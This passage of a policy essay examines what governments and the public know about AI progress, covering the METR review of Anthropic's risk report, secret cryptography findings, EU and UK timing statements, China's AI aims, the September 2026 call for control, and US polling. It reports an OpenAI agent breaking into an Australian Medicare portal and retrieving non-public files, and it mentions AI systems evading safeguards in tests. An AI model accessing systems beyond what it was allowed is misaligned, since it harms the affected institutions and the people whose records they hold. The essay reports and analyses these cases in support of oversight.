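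A factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Companies preparing to sell shares must disclose important risks to investors, but no comparable federal law required Anthropic to disclose them to the officials responsible for AI security.

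Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR access at all. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise earlier in the year in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about the pace of progress. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence, which suggests that members of Congress have not seen it.

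### The Medicare breach

For about a month in 2026, OpenAI knew of an attack on Australian government computers that the government did not know about. In June, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending while running internally, without the usual safeguards of a public model. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent retrieved both public and non-public files.

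The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from them.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
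| September 11 | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the flaw exists | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| By September 24 | The public learns of it | 97 |

OpenAI apparently didn't know about the break-in for much of the first 54 days. Its staff found it while reviewing billions of past agent runs. Until then, a law requiring prompt disclosure would not have helped, because the company didn't know what its own software had done.

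OpenAI's delay over the next 29 days is harder to excuse, because it knew that its agent had broken into a foreign government's system. When it told the agency, it wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public. It said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the agent may have compromised three other government systems.

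The Australian government also lost some time. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the people who could treat it as more than a software flaw. Once they knew, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. The public therefore learned of the breach after a delay by OpenAI and then a much shorter one by the government.

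California's reporting rule might not have helped. It covers incidents in which a developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt, along with a few other serious cases, so it probably wouldn't cover an agent that broke into a statistics portal and injured nobody. Australia now plans to introduce its own AI safety law in 2027.

### The unpublished cryptography findings

Officials also knew more than the public in another case, which surfaced in the first days of December 2026. Banks, hospitals and messaging services rely on encryption that would take today's computers far too long to break. Governments have been preparing to replace much of it because a large quantum computer could break it quickly. The 2026 intelligence threat assessment said that no country had yet built one.

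On November 30 Anthropic published new results, including an attack on some of the mathematics behind the replacement methods. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack did not break the American standards and advised everyone to continue the switch. The US standards agency said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards. Up to this point, outsiders could follow the argument because the papers were public.

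Britain's cybersecurity agency also confirmed the existence of unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use, separate from Anthropic's, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026). Those discoveries led American officials to urge a faster switch that week, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Organizations such as hospitals could learn that they should hurry but could not read the research behind that advice.

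This kind of secrecy makes sense because publishing a weakness before people have replaced the vulnerable systems would help attackers, who may already be storing intercepted messages, hoping to read them later. Anthropic similarly said that publishing what it redacted would help the wrong people. In both cases the public received a conclusion without most of the evidence. The cryptographic advice is easier to accept on trust, because organizations needed to make the switch anyway and lose little by making it sooner. Acting on a claim that AI progress has doubled could mean slowing down an industry or spending billions to speed it up, so voters have more reason to want the evidence.

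### Where the larger gap lies

The information gap between companies and government is larger for the timing of AGI. The most useful evidence is about how quickly unreleased models are improving and how much of the research those models do themselves. Companies produce that evidence and decide who sees it, and Anthropic decided which parts an outside investigator could print. Officials can ask for it, and they received a briefing on Mythos weeks before the public announcement. But a briefing on one dangerous model doesn't replace regular figures on the pace of research, and no public record shows that any federal agency receives such figures.

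Officials have secret sources, which may be very good on China. But Buchanan based his forecast on public trends, and Vance and Bessent seem to have learned about the newest models from briefings, company executives and worried banks rather than from a secret forecast.

Companies have not hidden their conclusions either. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, and said the companies were close to automating that research fully. IFP, a Washington policy institute, examined the letter and found evidence of rapid progress toward full automation, but thought people understood much less about how far it would accelerate AI. Senators could read the letter, but they could not check it against the companies' own data.

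The information gap between government and the public is wider for specific dangers, such as a flaw in encryption or the results of a classified hacking test. The gap also makes officials' beliefs harder to judge, because voters cannot tell whether the intelligence agencies have written a secret estimate of when AGI will arrive or, if they have, whether the president is following it.

The Pentagon's committee could narrow both gaps in January. To do so, its leaders would have to ask companies for the kind of figures Anthropic removed from METR's assessment, then decide how much to include in the public part of the committee's report.

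## What other governments have said about timing

Few leaders outside the United States have named a year by which AI might think like a person. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, did so in May 2025. That November, scientists asked her to withdraw the remark, and a spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI so soon. British and Chinese officials have mostly talked about the pace of AI progress or its adoption instead. The 22 leaders who called for control of frontier AI in September 2026 gave no date.

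### How "some expect" became "we expect"

In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, von der Leyen (2025) argued that the European Union's seven-year budget, which the Commission drafts, was too rigid. Officials commit 90 percent of the money at the start, and they designed the current budget in 2019 and 2020. She gave AI as one example of what they had failed to foresee. Back then, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but now "we expect this to happen already next year".

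She then said it was impossible to know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget. She was using a confident forecast for 2026 to argue that officials should not rely on forecasts, but her case for flexibility needed only the point that expectations had changed a lot in five years.

In February, at the Paris summit where Vance spoke, she had attributed a similarly worded forecast to other people. "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time," she said in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*.

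| When | What the Commission or its president said | Who held the expectation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Models may approach human reasoning within a year | "Some" |
| May 2025 | AI will approach human reasoning in 2026 | "We" |
| Autumn 2025 | The forecast drew on experts and scientific literature | Four named people |
| November 2025 | Progress is faster than older forecasts suggested | Nobody, as far as human-level AI in 2026 is concerned |

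The forecast date hardly changed between February and May, but von der Leyen had adopted other people's expectation as the Commission's own.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, used the EU's freedom of information rules to ask the European Commission for the evidence. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named four experts. Three run companies that profit from high expectations of AI: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning professor in Montreal.

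Those sources expressed less certainty than the speech. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2024, Huang said that AI would pass most human tests within five years, or by 2029. Bengio chaired an international report on AI safety, published in January 2025, which concluded that capabilities might advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. From these sources, an official could reasonably have said that AI might approach human reasoning in 2026, but "we expect" was a much stronger claim.

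On November 10, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). They dismissed the executives' claims as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (text reprinted in peberanek's Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that they also warned she was feeding a speculative bubble and making it harder for the Commission to regulate the companies it was quoting. Within a week, more than 200 scientists and scholars had signed.

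The scientists weakened their letter by naming the three executives but not Bengio, the one source without a product to sell. They also complained that the executives had offered no "formal proof", which nobody can give for a forecast. But the scientists were right that four people's opinions do not amount to an assessment, particularly when three of them sell AI or the chips it runs on. The Irish group then complained to the EU's ombudsman that the Commission's answer contained a web link marked as coming from ChatGPT. If that is correct, staff had used OpenAI's chatbot in preparing a reply that cited OpenAI's chief executive.

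The Commission's spokesperson told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, in *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios and "not guessing the future". Von der Leyen should have said the same in May. The spokesperson could fairly add that "approach human reasoning" is a weaker claim than "human-level AI". The phrase is also so vague that its accuracy is hard to judge even at the end of 2026. The best AI agent can now do about two in five freelance projects as well as a professional, and people may reasonably disagree about whether that approaches human reasoning.

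The remark probably had little effect on policy by itself. In its "AI Continent" plan, published in April before the speech, the Commission had already written that the next frontier models should bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". Shrishak and Birhane (2025), who both signed the scientists' letter, quote this passage in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*. They argue that such speculation costs taxpayers money and strains the environment, since the EU wants to triple its data center capacity within five to seven years. But a European government might want more data centers anyway, to depend less on American cloud companies.

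The Commission's later actions also fit poorly with a firm belief in human-like AI by 2026. Nine days after the scientists' letter, it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. An official who expected AI to approach human reasoning the next year would normally want them sooner, unless she thought the rules would stop Europe from keeping up.

### Britain's two-year window

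British ministers have become more worried without giving dates. In October 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that, in the most unlikely and extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that people did not need to lose sleep over it yet. In September 2026 Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the UN Security Council that AI executives had said "in stark terms" that they could not prevent disaster by themselves. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he said, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He promised to make control of AI central to Britain's leadership of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Like von der Leyen, he relied on what company leaders said, but he repeated a warning about risk rather than a date.

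Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the government. In its first trends report, in December 2025, it used a measure much like METR's and estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, AI that can complete hour-long tasks today will complete eight-hour tasks in two years. This is far better evidence than an executive's prediction because the institute ran the tests itself, but it doesn't give a date for AGI.

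British emergency planners also look two years ahead. The National Security Risk Assessment is the government's classified ranking of the emergencies the country might face, from floods to terrorist attacks. Assessors estimate how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), assessors leave out emerging risks more than two years away, and those they consider less likely than once in 100,000 years.

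If a British official in December 2026 expected AGI in the middle of 2029, she might think it was very near. But that date is about six months outside the assessment's window, so the assessment would not cover the dangers she expected AGI to bring.

The likelihood limit is less strict than it sounds. A 1-in-1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe over the next two years is about 1 in 2,000 a year, which is 50 times the minimum. But assessors need a number to compare with that minimum, and although they have long records of floods, nobody has a record of advanced AI escaping human control. Their guesses might range from one in a million, which would leave the risk out, to one in a hundred, which would put it near the top.

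Planners also treat AI as a chronic pressure that makes other risks worse, rather than as a possible sudden emergency. That makes sense for the slow spread of misinformation, but less sense for an AI agent breaking into a government computer system, as happened in Australia.

The time limit is practical because emergency planners have to buy equipment and train people, and a list of everything that might happen by 2040 would be little help. Assessors can also add a risk once it could happen within two years, but that may not leave enough time, given that Biden's first chip controls took 21 months.

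Ranking emergencies by likelihood can fail even for familiar dangers. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the country prepared for a flu pandemic. But it was poorly prepared for COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. Mengesha and colleagues therefore suggest planning around what the government would need to be able to do in an emergency. Officials don't have to agree on a date for AGI to work out who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud servers, which department would take charge, and whether anyone could legally order the servers shut down.

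In a small trial of the method, the researchers rated 13 of the 65 government abilities they had listed, each at most twice. They judged that most of the 13 would not be ready in time without preparation, and that the state was less prepared for loss of control than for AI-assisted hacking. With so few ratings, these results are only suggestive.

The British government's main tool for ranking emergencies is designed to look no more than two years ahead, but the Government Office for Science has looked further and considered rapid progress. It has described five ways the world might look in 2030, including "Take-off" and "Slow Burn", but did not tell departments what they would need to be able to do in each.

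### What China is racing for

Many American arguments for reaching AGI first depend on what the Chinese government wants. In 2017 it set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI such as a chatbot, so depending on the translation, readers can interpret the statement as a plan to match the human mind or as a reaction to ChatGPT.

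China's official plans since then have mostly been about using AI. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for technological self-reliance and AI development that put applications first. He also warned that AI brought unprecedented risks. That August the government published its "AI Plus" plan, which calls for more than 70 percent of the economy's key sectors to use AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. It also calls for China to become an "intelligent society" by 2035. These targets are for how widely people use AI, not how capable it becomes. In October 2025 Party leaders said China should take the lead in industrial uses of AI under the next five-year plan, and AI Plus remained part of the plan that the legislature approved in March 2026.

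People who believe Beijing is racing for AGI point to Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that AGI is his goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain and that the real aim was superintelligence. The state also supports a research institute in Beijing devoted to general AI. Because large Chinese companies have close ties to the Party, officials are unlikely to disapprove of these ambitions. Beijing could also keep a crash program secret, as Washington did with the Manhattan Project.

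The opposing case, that Xi does not expect AGI soon, rests on how the government behaves. In July 2025 Xi complained that officials kept proposing the same projects, including AI and computing power, and asked whether every province should develop those industries. A leader who expected AGI to decide the world's balance of power within two or three years would be more likely to concentrate China's computing power than to worry about duplicated local investment. He would also have reason to stop companies from giving away their best models. Yet at the Security Council in September 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries to promote open-source models and warned against technology blocs and "digital hegemony".

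Public evidence can't prove whether the Chinese government is mainly pursuing AGI or the wide adoption of AI. Chips, engineers and better models help with both, so China's heavy spending on AI doesn't show which one it prioritizes. American intelligence agencies judged that China wants to be the most influential AI power by 2030, but it could achieve that by selling useful models to most of the world without building AGI. On balance, the public record fits a government that cares most about adoption and lets its companies aim for AGI, partly because their models also help with adoption. The government's priorities could change quickly if one of those companies came close to building AGI.

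China's leaders have also been more open than Trump to international rules. They proposed a world organization for AI cooperation in 2025, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to oversight within the UN. This is only weak evidence of how soon they expect dangerous AI, because a country that is behind has an interest in rules that might slow the one ahead.

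### The September 2026 call for control

On September 21, 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). At its launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed, including Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mark Carney of Canada, Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, Lawrence Wong of Singapore and von der Leyen. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed about two days after his office learned of the Medicare breach. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. By the next day, the number of countries had risen to 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

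The leaders asked for mandatory testing of models before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and a possible international institution. They were more cautious about timing than von der Leyen was in her speech. They said scientists and executives were warning that development "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks", but gave no year and did not use the term AGI. As evidence, they cited AI systems that had already evaded safeguards in tests and gained access to real computer systems without permission.

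They also left out self-improving AI, which many of the shortest timelines depend on. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, responded with *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026). His concern is reasonable, because testing before release may come too late if the danger arises when a company privately uses one model to build the next. But a statement that mentioned self-improvement might have attracted fewer signatures, since leaders would have had to take a side on a disputed forecast.

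The proposed institution would instead bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed", so they would not have to agree on when AGI will arrive. A leader who expects it in 2028 and one who expects it in 2050 could both agree to meet if a model reaches a stated level of ability. They would still have to agree on the level and on who checks whether a model has reached it. Mengesha and colleagues warn that arguments over thresholds can block joint action, as they have in climate talks.

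The companies' own warnings helped start the initiative. Five days before the launch, Støre said that if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). The week before, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had publicly warned about the speed of AI development. Hallas notes that the leaders' proposal resembles one from Anthropic (*Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, 2026).

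The scientists who criticized von der Leyen might object that politicians were again repeating what companies told them. This case differs because a company that asks for outside control invites costs as well as attention. But, as Vance argued in Paris, rules can also protect established companies. The signatories had better evidence than the Commission had in 2025 because they could point to break-ins that had already happened.

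The United States did not sign the leaders' statement. Two days later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause development or "constrain it with new global governance structure". He did not mention the statement by name. According to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026), a Semafor column, Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", a position even Xi did not share.

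This was already American policy. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June Jacob Helberg, by then an under secretary of state, had urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction. At the time, the Commerce Department was still barring Anthropic from offering its best models to foreigners without permission. Helberg had sat on the commission that in 2024 proposed a crash program to build AGI, so his opposition to global rules is little evidence that he thinks AGI is distant.

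European governments continued to pursue international cooperation on AI security. France, which had convened the Security Council meeting, published a *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) on November 9. Three days later, Britain and Norway agreed to work together on AI security and international governance. American and Chinese companies still build nearly all the models that could cross the thresholds these governments have in mind.

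## How official views compare with what the public expects

Surveys support only part of what people who follow AI policy often say, that officials expect AGI soon and the public does not. Employees of at least one leading AI company expect much faster progress than the public does, but most officials have never given a date for AGI. Ordinary Americans give early or late dates depending on what pollsters ask. Most of them sound more worried about AI than the White House does.

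### Anthropic's employees and everyone else

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and a large sample of American adults mostly the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of the staff and 39 percent of the adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do.

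The polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults online between August 11 and 23, and Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from all its departments between August 9 and 12. According to Junghwan Park's Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery. Respondents were to judge only what would be technically possible, whether or not any employer would use it. Half of the adults answered questions about 2027, and the other half about 2030.

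Depending on the question, between 12 and 21 percent of the adults answered "don't know", and the researchers left them out. The 39 percent is therefore a share of adults who had an opinion. Counting the undecided would lower it to between 31 and 34 percent. Employees could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
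| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (adults with jobs) | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030 | 5% (adults with jobs) | More than half |
| A task suited to AI already takes them a quarter of the time or less | 26% (adults who use AI at work) | 59% |
| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

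The researchers calculated the growth rates in the last row by feeding each person's answers into Anthropic's own economic model. Nobody in either group predicted these rates directly, so they depend on the model as much as on the respondents. The public's figure of 5.4 percent is lower than that of Anthropic's staff, but it is still about double the American economy's usual growth of 2 or 3 percent a year in recent decades.

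Public expectations may also be rising. Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in late September, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39 to 44 percent, the largest change on any item. With samples this large, chance alone probably doesn't explain the rise, but people who volunteer for online panels are not a random sample of the country.

In both groups, people who thought AI would do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The researchers concluded that Anthropic's staff and the public largely agree on how automation affects jobs but have different experience of what AI can do. That is plausible, since many of the staff write software, which AI does unusually well. They also chose to work at an AI company, and many would profit if it succeeded, so their forecasts may be too high for reasons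 unrelated to experience.

None of these employees is a government official. The claim about officials and the public often relies on the expectations of AI developers instead of those of the officials they brief. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan knew the industry as well as anyone in the White House, and in 2025 both rejected the idea that AGI was imminent. Experience with AI tools may also matter, and many officials may have had less of it than an office worker with a chatbot subscription, because Biden's White House staff could not use frontier models on government computers.

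### Early dates from the public

In 2023, the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organization, asked Americans when they expected advanced AI. The median respondent expected AGI in two years and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. Those dates, 2025 for AGI and 2028 for superintelligence, are sooner than almost any official has suggested in public.

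The institute did not define any of the three terms, and the answers suggest that many people understood AGI to mean something modest. Respondents expected AGI three years before human-level AI, though under most definitions the two are nearly the same. In 2023, someone who had just watched ChatGPT write a poem, a recipe and a cover letter could reasonably have called it artificial, intelligent and general, and assumed that a finished version was a year or two away.

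Respondents also gave the same date for human-level AI and superintelligence. Many probably didn't distinguish between the two and gave a similar number for both, though a few AI researchers do expect superintelligence to follow almost immediately, because human-level systems could improve themselves. Five years is also a convenient answer for people who think something is coming but have never considered when.

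The public looks far more cautious when the question describes a particular ability. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting events. From April 20 to May 11, 2026, it asked when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

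The two sets of public answers are hard to reconcile. If AI cannot reliably do a day's programming in 2036, it could hardly have been superintelligent in 2028. The surveys were taken three years apart with different respondents, so some of the difference may reflect a real change in opinion. But people would have had to start expecting slower progress during years when AI improved a lot. The difference in wording is a better explanation.

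The 2037 date is also somewhat doubtful. The institute asked how long a task AI would be able to complete, at the same success rate, by the end of 2026. The public's median answer was 3 hours, close to the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes about one and a half doublings. If task length doubled every seven months, as RAND's reviewers reported for METR's similar measure, AI would reach 8 hours in about ten months, or late 2027, whereas the public's two answers imply about ten years.

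Few people without a special interest in AI would do that calculation. They would have to know what METR measures and that it has been growing exponentially, and most of us find exponential growth hard to imagine even when we know about it. The experts' answers also imply a slowdown, though a much smaller one. The near-term forecasts were out of date before the survey closed. On May 8 METR added an early version of Mythos to its results, at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so AI had passed the public's estimate for December more than seven months early.

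The institute's survey and Anthropic's show the same pattern. Ordinary people and specialists roughly agree about AI today and in the next few months, but their expectations diverge more the further ahead they look.

In an Elon University survey of US adults from May 14 to 18, 2026, 18 percent thought AI already had a heavy influence on their daily routine, and another 45 percent expected it to within five years (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). Only 16 percent thought it would never affect them significantly. Most Americans therefore expect AI to matter soon, but these answers don't show how capable they think it will be, because a routine can change a great deal without AGI, as it did with smartphones.

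### Expert forecasts for different milestones

Experts disagree about dates at least as much as the public does. The median forecast for AGI was 2050 among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and 2047 among its superforecasters. But the institute set a demanding standard. A commercially available system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It would also have to cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labor it replaced.

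Under that definition, weak performance in a single profession could delay AGI for years. If AI surpassed nearly every lawyer, programmer and accountant in 2032 but remained mediocre at negotiating the release of hostages, it would not yet count as AGI. Neither would a system that did all the work brilliantly but cost ten times as much as human workers. Governments would need to respond to either system long before it met the definition.

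The two medians also come with a condition that summaries tend to drop. Panelists first gave the chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, for which the median was 80 percent among both experts and superforecasters. They then gave a date on the assumption that it would. Experts put the chance at 25 percent by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, given that assumption. Multiplying each by 80 percent gives an overall chance of about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The date by which the experts thought AGI more likely than not is therefore somewhere in the late 2050s. (The sum is rough, because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly.)

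Even a 20 percent chance by 2039 is substantial for a technology this important. An official could accept the experts' cautious forecast and still want the government to start preparing in 2026.

The panelists were predicting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, not when it would first exist. Someone who expected AGI in 2040, but thought most of the panel would not agree it had arrived until 2045, should have answered 2045. This kind of question avoids the need for an outside judge, but readers can easily mistake the answers for forecasts of when AGI will arrive. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report after critics found an error in how it had handled such a question.

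People who forecast easier milestones give much earlier dates. In November 2026, DeepMind's Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He means a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is far less than matching the best professionals in every occupation. The AI boom has made him more confident than he was in his even-odds forecast of 2011, but it hasn't changed his date much.

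The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", forecasts when AI will reach the "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters shortened their timelines slightly again and said they felt somewhat more confident. The milestone covers one occupation, in which AI is already strong, at companies with strong reasons to automate it.

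Other specialists went further in November. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, a report for Defense One, Croxton (2026) cites experts who say superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up AI research and could create a runaway loop. "As soon as" gives the early end of a range. A forecaster could see a 5 percent chance of superintelligence in 2027, and so warn that it might come next year, while putting her median in 2045. Such a warning can be justified, but it is a mistake to compare it directly with the 2050 median.

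| Milestone | Who gave the forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Specialists cited by Croxton | Possible as early as 2027 |
| "Minimal AGI" | Legg | 65% chance before 2028 |
| A company would sooner lose its programmers than its AI | Kokotajlo | Median of mid-2028 |
| Eight-hour software tasks, 80 percent success | Superforecasters, experts, public | 2028, 2030, 2037 |
| AGI, with no definition supplied | The public in 2023 | Two years, or 2025 |
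| Better than the 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation | Superforecasters, experts | 2047, 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

Choosing different rows from this table can produce almost any gap between officials and the public. Buchanan, for example, expected something close to AGI before January 2029. That made him slightly more cautious than the Sentience Institute's respondents, who expected human-level AI in 2028. But his date was about eight years earlier than the public's date for day-long programming tasks, and 21 years earlier than the experts' median for AGI. None of these comparisons is fair, because in each one the two forecasts are about different things.

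A fair comparison needs different groups to answer the same question in the same words at about the same time. Two of the surveys did that, and both found that the public expected slower progress than people who knew more about AI, namely AI researchers, skilled forecasters and Anthropic's employees. For day-long programming tasks, the public's forecast was seven years later than the experts' and nine years later than the superforecasters'. Cabinet secretaries were not among the groups compared, so we can only guess how they would have answered.

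The institute's panelists also answered about six months before METR published its findings on Anthropic, so their forecasts don't reflect that important evidence. They had already raised their expectations over the previous nine months. On a ten-point scale of a technology's effect on society, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8, experts who answered both times raised their average forecast for AI in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25, so the gap between specialists and the public had grown.

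### Worry without a date

Most recent polls about AI have asked people how they feel about it, though many commentators treat the answers as forecasts. In the AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 2026, 64 percent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A person can think AI is moving too fast because data centers are raising their electricity bill, without having any opinion about AGI.

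Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 38 percent of Americans were very concerned, and 35 percent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That is 73 percent in total, but the question gave no time frame, and its phrase "could potentially" allows for very small chances. Someone who puts the risk at 2 percent by the end of the century might sensibly say they were somewhat concerned.

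People can worry about AI without expecting very capable systems soon. Suppose that 73 percent of adults are concerned about survival and 39 percent expect AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Even if everyone in the second group is also in the first, 34 percent of adults are concerned without expecting such an AI by 2030. The true share will differ because the figures come from different polls and the second excludes undecided people, but it is very unlikely to be small.

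The Forecasting Research Institute's results also suggest that worry about AI does not come mainly from short timelines. About 58 percent of its experts and 70 percent of its superforecasters thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public, which expected the slowest progress of the three groups.

So the polls suggest that Americans are unpersuaded by their leaders' reassurances, but they don't show that Americans expect AGI soon. President Trump's "hoax" post and Vice President Vance's dismissal of Skynet came in the same month as the Quinnipiac poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, also found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

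Officials and the public differ most over what the government should put first. Competition with China has been the main argument for American AI policy under two presidents, and Trump has resisted slowing development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. In an AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share said so about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, which ranked last among the aims listed.

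That ranking has a weakness, because respondents could call everything important without having to choose. Quinnipiac asked about a tradeoff and found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But the question did not mention China, so respondents did not have to consider Vance's old worry that China would ignore a pause. Some supporters might have hesitated if they had.

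Few Americans want to abandon the technology. When Quinnipiac offered respondents four options for the pace of development, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News also found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it. If the president had wanted to follow public opinion, he could have made the testing in his June order mandatory, which would have fallen far short of a ban.

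In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent of people were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous agents. Vance and Bessent also put human misuse first in the spring, so the public and the administration are closer on this point than the angry tone of the debate suggests. But the large minority more concerned about autonomous agents was worried about the kind of event that had already happened at Hugging Face.

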